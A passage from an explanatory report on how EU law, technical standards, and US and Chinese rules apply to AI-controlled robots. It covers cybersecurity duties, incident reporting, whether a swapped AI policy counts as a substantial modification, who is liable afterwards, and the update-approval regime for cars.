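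Makers also lack a finished standard that shows how much protection is enough. The planned standard, EN 50742, covers software, data and interfaces to remote devices, according to *Safety of machinery*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked in January for a delay until December 2027. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, records that officials foresaw no delay and aimed to have the standard published in October. The consultancy IBF Solutions describes EN 50742 as a final draft.

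The manufacturers' complaint was fair, since even an October standard would have left them only three months to apply it. But the legal duty has been public since 2023, and it will apply whether or not the standard is ready. Until the standard is ready, each manufacturer has to justify its own protections.

### Updates and reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act can cover software that runs away from the product. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that remote processing counts as part of a product if it happens at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed it or had it designed under its responsibility. A robot maker's own policy server meets all three conditions. A general-purpose model from an unrelated company probably doesn't meet the last one, although the robot may depend on it just as much.

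From December 2027, products must have secure default settings, control access, and protect programs, commands and configuration against unauthorised changes. Makers must distribute updates securely and provide free security fixes, generally for at least five years. A signature check that customers have to turn on themselves, like the one at the Polish wind farms, would be hard to defend under these rules.

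The reporting duty has already begun. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The duty also covers products on the market before December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

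Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's discovery does not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. Nobody has published evidence of attacks through the Shark flaw, so SharkNinja would probably not have had to report it even if the duty had existed in March. An intruder inserting a policy into a maker's update channel would be a much clearer case of a severe incident.

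### AI rules for machines

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its full high-risk requirements to some AI systems in machinery from August 2027. The Omnibus removed most of that direct effect and instead requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a web page that reproduces the amendments, shows that they change only Articles 8, 20 and 47 of the Machinery Regulation, so its starting date, in Article 54, is unchanged.

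EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, expects that makers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe published criticism that the change temporarily leaves machines without equivalent AI rules. Such rules are missing for matters such as the quality of training data. But the Regulation already has some rules for self-evolving systems, and the duty to protect against tampering applies whether or not a robot uses AI.

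### Does a swapped policy make a new machine?

If a change to a robot counts as a "substantial modification", whoever made it takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer and must assess the robot again. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
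2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

If a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged address, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the legal result depends on the robot and on what its maker had planned.

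| Swap | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The maker planned for new models and assessed the risks | Not substantial |
| Nobody planned the swap, but the arm is behind a fence and its local limits still protect people | Not substantial |
| Nobody planned the swap, and a mobile arm now moves so fast near people that it needs a new scanner connected to its safety controller | Substantial |
| The new model arrives with the wrong normalisation limits, and restoring the right ones solves the problem | Probably not substantial, but the robot is unsafe until then |

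A digital change can be substantial unless it was planned. Greater danger alone doesn't make a change substantial, because the change must also require the kinds of protection listed in the fourth condition. A dangerous swap that needs only a software correction may therefore not count as substantial. The maker must still correct a robot that doesn't meet the safety requirements, whether or not anyone has substantially modified it.

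A provider could also argue that it changed only its own server and never modified the machine. This argument is weak where the server decides every movement, because the definition covers digital changes and concerns their effect on the machine's safety.

The harder question is how precisely a maker must foresee a future model. The European Union states in the recitals that the risk assessment should cover software updates the maker foresees at the time of sale. A maker that writes "the model may change" in the manual shows that it expected a swap, but does little to show that it assessed one. A more convincing assessment would define limits on speed, force, tools and tasks within which any policy is acceptable, and show that the robot's own hardware enforces them.

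Official guidance may settle some of this, but the Commission was still drafting its guide to the Regulation in April, and the guide won't be binding.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines the same term differently. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. A new policy that turned a laundry robot into a kitchen robot could therefore be a substantial change even if the robot needed no new guard.

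### Who is responsible after a swap

A maker that planned for the swap remains the manufacturer and has to fix or recall the robot if the new policy makes it unsafe. If a factory connects the robot to a policy the maker didn't plan for, and the change is substantial, the factory becomes the manufacturer. The factory then has to assess the robot, prepare the technical documents and declare that the robot complies. A private owner who makes such a change for their own use is exempt.

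The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change isn't substantial.

On a literal reading of the law, a model provider would become the manufacturer if it made an unplanned, substantial change, because the duty falls on whoever carries out the modification. But the provider may not know whether the robot is a tabletop arm or a wheel loader, so it couldn't assess the robot. The provider would probably argue that the robot's maker accepted future changes when it chose a hosted service. If that is right, the swap was foreseen and the maker remains responsible. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change would avoid much of this dispute, but it can't remove duties that the law places on either company.

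EU law also requires employers to give workers safe equipment, so a factory that noticed its robot moving differently could not legally keep using it while the maker and provider argued over who was responsible.

Compensation for injuries follows separate rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect caused by an update or a connected service under its control, and the supplier of a defective component can be liable too. An injured person could therefore claim against both the robot maker and the model provider. They would have to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that either company was careless.

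### What technical standards add

Standards are usually voluntary, but they contain the engineering detail that laws leave out. If the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In April, the Commission was reviewing about 670 older machinery standards for listing and planned to note where they fall short on new subjects such as AI.

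ISO 10218:2025 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the task and the surroundings. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety, and Part 2 now includes the guidance from ISO/TS 15066. Because Part 2 covers the whole application, a new policy that changes the task should prompt a new risk assessment even if the robot arm stays the same. The standard doesn't cover household or medical robots.

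It also fits humanoids poorly, because they can fall when they stop. ISO 25785-1, still a draft, is meant for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. Until ISO finishes it, no dedicated international standard defines a safe stop for such robots. The standard would not cover humanoids in homes, because its scope is industrial.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial security, covers the network around the robot. It divides a plant into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. A policy server and a robot's safety controller would normally belong in separate zones. The series also defines four security levels according to the attacker a system should withstand:

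| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach by accident or casually |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods and few resources |
| 3 | A skilled attacker with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | A skilled attacker with extensive resources |

At level 2 and above, an embedded device such as a robot controller must check that an update is authentic and unaltered before installing it. Devices that control a physical process must also be able to go to a predetermined state when they can't operate normally, which for an arm could mean holding still. But the series was designed around industrial controllers and has no specific requirement for a server to prove which neural network produced a command, so a maker could follow it and still not notice a provider swapping the network without telling them.

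### What carmakers already have to do

Car regulators have gone further. UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle type from development until after production ends. An approval authority checks the system and certifies it for up to three years, and the carmaker must report on its monitoring at least once a year. UN Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The EU has applied both regulations to all new cars since July 2024.

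Before each update, the carmaker must assess whether it affects any system that the authority approved. If it does, the maker may need an extended or new approval before releasing the update. An identification number links the approved systems to their software versions, and inspectors can read it through a standard port in the car. If the car doesn't store this number, the maker must give the authority the software versions. For updates sent over the air, the car must be able to return to its previous version or a safe state if installation fails. It must also prevent driving during an update that would be unsafe to install while the car is moving.

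The Machinery Regulation also requires a robot to identify its safety software, but usually no authority has approved that version, so an inspector who reads the version number may still have to rely on the maker's own assessment of whether it is safe. Approval before every significant update would be slow for a robot whose policy changes monthly. Regulators could better apply the approach used for cars by requiring a readable record of every policy and approval of the local safety software, which should change rarely.

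### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general machine rules and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The voluntary national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts ISO 10218.

Medical robots are an exception. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities. A maker can also ask the FDA to authorise in advance a plan that specifies future changes to an AI model and how the maker will test them. Changes outside that plan may need a new review. For foreseen updates, this process is much clearer than the EU's test.

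China's 2021 rules on network product vulnerabilities require makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. In China, a maker would therefore have to report a flaw like the one in Unitree's setup channel as soon as it confirmed the flaw, while in the EU it would have to do so only if attackers used it. Through these reports, the Chinese government also learns about flaws that makers haven't yet fixed.

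China has mandatory national standards for cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) in cars, which have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its industry ministry has set up a committee to develop standards for humanoid robots, but under Chinese law industry standards are recommendations unless another rule makes them binding.
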